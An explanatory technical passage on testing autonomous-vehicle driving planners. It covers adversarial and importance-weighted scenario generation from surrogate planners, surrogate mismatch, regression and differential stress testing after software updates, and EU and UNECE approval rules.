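The tester needs to know roughly where the planner is likely to fail in order to make those situations common in the test. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) get this information from a surrogate planner that combines the Intelligent Driver Model with a standard model of lane changing, in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*.

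They begin with a model of ordinary highway traffic, built from recordings made in Michigan. At each moment, every nearby vehicle can accelerate or brake by various amounts or change lane, and the recordings supply the probability of each manoeuvre. The program multiplies this probability by the chance that the manoeuvre would lead to a crash with the surrogate:

$$V(u \mid s) = P(u \mid s)\; P(\text{crash} \mid s, u)$$

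Here $s$ is the current traffic situation and $u$ is the manoeuvre. A high value means that the manoeuvre is both fairly common and dangerous. The program adds up these values for each vehicle and alters only the vehicle with the highest total, choosing its manoeuvre with probability

$$q(u \mid s) = \varepsilon\, P(u \mid s) + (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{V(u \mid s)}{\sum_{u'} V(u' \mid s)}$$

The first term keeps some ordinary driving in the mixture, and the second favours manoeuvres that endanger the surrogate. The setting $\varepsilon$ controls the balance, and the researchers recommend 0.5. All other vehicles follow the traffic model.

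The program altered about six manoeuvres per mile, less than 2% of those made by nearby vehicles. Altering so few keeps the estimate stable, because the weight of a whole test is the product of the weights at every altered moment. A test with hundreds of altered manoeuvres could have a very large weight or one close to zero.

Feng and colleagues tested two simulated cars. One used the same kind of driving models as the surrogate, and the other had learned to drive by reinforcement learning. The weighted crash rates matched those from ordinary simulated traffic for both cars, even though the surrogate was not of the second car's type. This took about 500 times fewer tests than ordinary simulated traffic for the first car and 6,000 times fewer for the second.

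In the later study, Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to set the probability of the adversarial manoeuvre at each moment. They also tested a second car in the finished environment without adjusting the environment for it. The estimate was again accurate, and it took about a thousandth as many tests as ordinary traffic would need. On two test tracks, they ran a real car among simulated vehicles that its software treated as real traffic, and reached their target precision after 156 and 117 tests. They calculated that ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million tests at each track.

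More crashes during training did not always mean a better test. In one version, the network learned from situations produced by its own current behaviour. The crash rate rose during training, but the finished environment underestimated the car's true crash rate. Collecting the training data with a behaviour that stayed fixed as the network learned avoided this problem.

### When the surrogate is wrong

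A surrogate can hide the tested planner's failures if it is safe in situations where that planner crashes. In the formula above, a manoeuvre that poses no danger to the surrogate has $V = 0$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and the vehicle making the manoeuvre is the one being altered, the manoeuvre appears half as often as in ordinary traffic, and any crash it causes gets double weight. The estimate is still correct on average, but the tests are less likely than ordinary driving to find that crash.

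Yang, Bai, Feng and colleagues demonstrated this problem in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024). They simulated a car overtaking two others and used a very cautious surrogate to choose the tests. The tested car drove less cautiously, and the estimated crash rate did not converge to the car's crash rate in ordinary traffic. The researchers attribute this to the surrogate avoiding crashes that the tested car would have had, so the tests rarely included those situations.

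Their solution was to use three surrogates, with normal, aggressive and cautious driving styles. Giving the three equal influence produced correct estimates for all three cars that they tested. They then adjusted the mixture to suit each car:

$$\min_{\alpha}\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{s,u}\Big(Q(s,u) - \sum_{j}\alpha_j\,Q_j(s,u)\Big)^2$$

Here $Q(s,u)$ is the tested car's crash probability after manoeuvre $u$ in situation $s$, learned from trial runs, and $Q_j(s,u)$ is the same probability for surrogate $j$. The shares $\alpha_j$ can't be negative and must add up to 1. When one surrogate was identical to the tested car, the method gave it a 95% share.

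These are the average numbers of tests needed to reach the same precision, in millions.

| Tested car | Ordinary traffic | Equal mixture | Adjusted mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | 123 | 4.46 | 2.78 |
| The same model, fitted to driving data | 70.1 | 1.94 | 1.52 |
| Reinforcement-learned car | 157 | 5.74 | 3.67 |

Covering several driving styles saved many more tests than adjusting the mixture, which saved another 22% to 38% of the tests. Learning the shares in the mixture took fewer than 50,000 trial runs per car. The experiment covers only one type of manoeuvre and uses simple car models. No mixture can direct tests toward a failure that all the surrogates avoid.

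Missed failures are a more serious problem than false alarms, which only waste tests. Seyam and colleagues' surrogates missed nearly half of the real planners' collisions on ordinary samples. A developer who used such surrogates to estimate a crash rate would need to keep a substantial share of ordinary traffic in the tests.

The surrogate can also affect the result when the tester doesn't weight the crashes. In an experiment in *FREA* (2024), two planners drove among adversaries trained against different surrogates. When the adversaries were trained by a standard reinforcement-learning method, the planners' scores varied notably with the choice of surrogate. The scores were much steadier under *FREA*'s own method, which the paper attributes to a reward and feasibility limits that do not depend on the surrogate. Steadier scores make comparisons between planners fairer, but an adversary that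 ignores a planner's particular behaviour may also not expose its particular defects.

### What the weights depend on

Weighted results are only as accurate as the traffic model behind them. The 2021 study used recordings of daytime highway driving on dry roads, so its crash rates do not apply to rain, darkness or city streets. The study compared its estimates with simulated ordinary traffic, which confirms that the weighting works but doesn't test whether the traffic model is right.

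Errors in the probability of rare manoeuvres matter most. If drivers brake suddenly twice as often as the model assumes, the estimated rate of crashes caused by sudden braking will be half the true rate. Small errors in the probability of common manoeuvres matter less, unless those manoeuvres also lead to crashes.

People may also drive differently near an automated car, as *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (2023) acknowledges. Recordings of ordinary traffic would then give the wrong weights even if they described human drivers perfectly. For example, if people cut in front of automated cars more often because they expect the cars to yield, a model based on older recordings would underestimate the danger.

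### Testing again after a software update

An updated planner can fail in situations that the old version handled well, so it is safest to treat it as a new planner. Feng, Yan and colleagues warn that even a change in a car's configuration may require an entirely new round of testing.

Rerunning old failures is still worthwhile because it takes few resources and can reveal a defect that has returned. Developers should choose failures that were reproducible and avoidable, and cover every known root cause. For Apollo, a few scenarios for each of the 15 causes would be more useful than all 520 failures, 88 of which come from the same cause. The set should also include scenarios that the old version narrowly passed, because a small change in driving style could turn them into crashes.

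An updated planner can pass the old scenarios even if the defect remains. In the earlier example of a car crossing the ego vehicle's lane, just lowering the cruising speed would be enough to pass. Developers can catch this by rerunning each failed scenario with small changes in timing, speed and position.

Even these variants stay close to the old version's failures. Suppose an update removes all 15 of Apollo's known defects but adds a new one. The updated version could pass every old scenario and still be more dangerous if the new defect causes crashes in a common situation. Finding that defect requires running a new search on the updated version.

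The old version can help with that search. Feng, Yan and colleagues suggest building surrogates from the test results of earlier models, which should work well if the update is small. But the old version can't direct the search towards a failure that only the new version has. Adding other surrogates and some ordinary traffic reduces the risk of missing such a failure.

### Searching for differences between versions

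Developers can also search directly for situations where the new version fails and the old one doesn't. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2020) call this differential stress testing in *Adaptive Stress Testing*. They developed it for systems that warn pilots of an impending collision and tell them to climb or descend. The method simulates two systems side by side with the same random disturbances and uses reinforcement learning to search for disturbances that make only one of them fail. The search favours likely disturbances so that it doesn't return only bizarre cases.

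For two versions of a driving planner, a simplified form of the objective is

$$\tau^{*} = \arg\max_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}} \Big[J\big(\tau, e_{\text{new}}(\tau)\big) - J\big(\tau, e_{\text{old}}(\tau)\big)\Big]$$

The search scores an adversary's path $\tau$ highly if it endangers the new version and leaves the old one safe, so it favors scenarios that don't transfer between the two. This scoring also filters out crashes that no planner could avoid, because the old version avoided the crash in the same traffic.

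A difference found in this way doesn't prove that the new version is worse overall. In the crossing example, a search could find one arrival time that makes only the planner driving at 8 metres per second fail, and another that makes only the one driving at 10 fail. Developers should therefore run the search in both directions and estimate how often each kind of failure would occur on the road. They also need to run an ordinary search against the new version, because the differential search misses defects that both versions share.

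### What approval rules ask for

European Union rules for approving fully automated vehicles, set out in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, combine a common list of scenarios with evidence about the particular system. The list includes lane changes, turning and crossing, and emergency manoeuvres. Each scenario applies if it is relevant to the conditions in which the vehicle is meant to operate. The manufacturer must also identify any other scenarios relevant to those conditions, analyse the hazards of its own system, and submit its safety processes to an audit.

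The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) takes a similar approach. Its assessment method for automated driving combines a scenario catalogue with simulation, track tests, drives on public roads, an audit, and monitoring after the vehicle enters service. Its newer rules on automated driving systems also rely on a safety case, in which the manufacturer argues with evidence that the system is safe.

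So neither approach relies only on a fixed catalogue of scenarios. A manufacturer's evidence can include a search for its own planner's weaknesses, but scenarios chosen to suit a vehicle's operating conditions don't necessarily target those weaknesses. Two planners approved for the same streets could face the same listed scenarios even if they fail in completely different situations.

To cover those weaknesses, an assessor could ask for the results of a search against the exact software version submitted for approval. The manufacturer would need to report how long the search ran, which situations it could alter and whether it could find known defects. After an update, the assessor would need the same information for the new version, because the original results came from testing software that the vehicle no longer runs.
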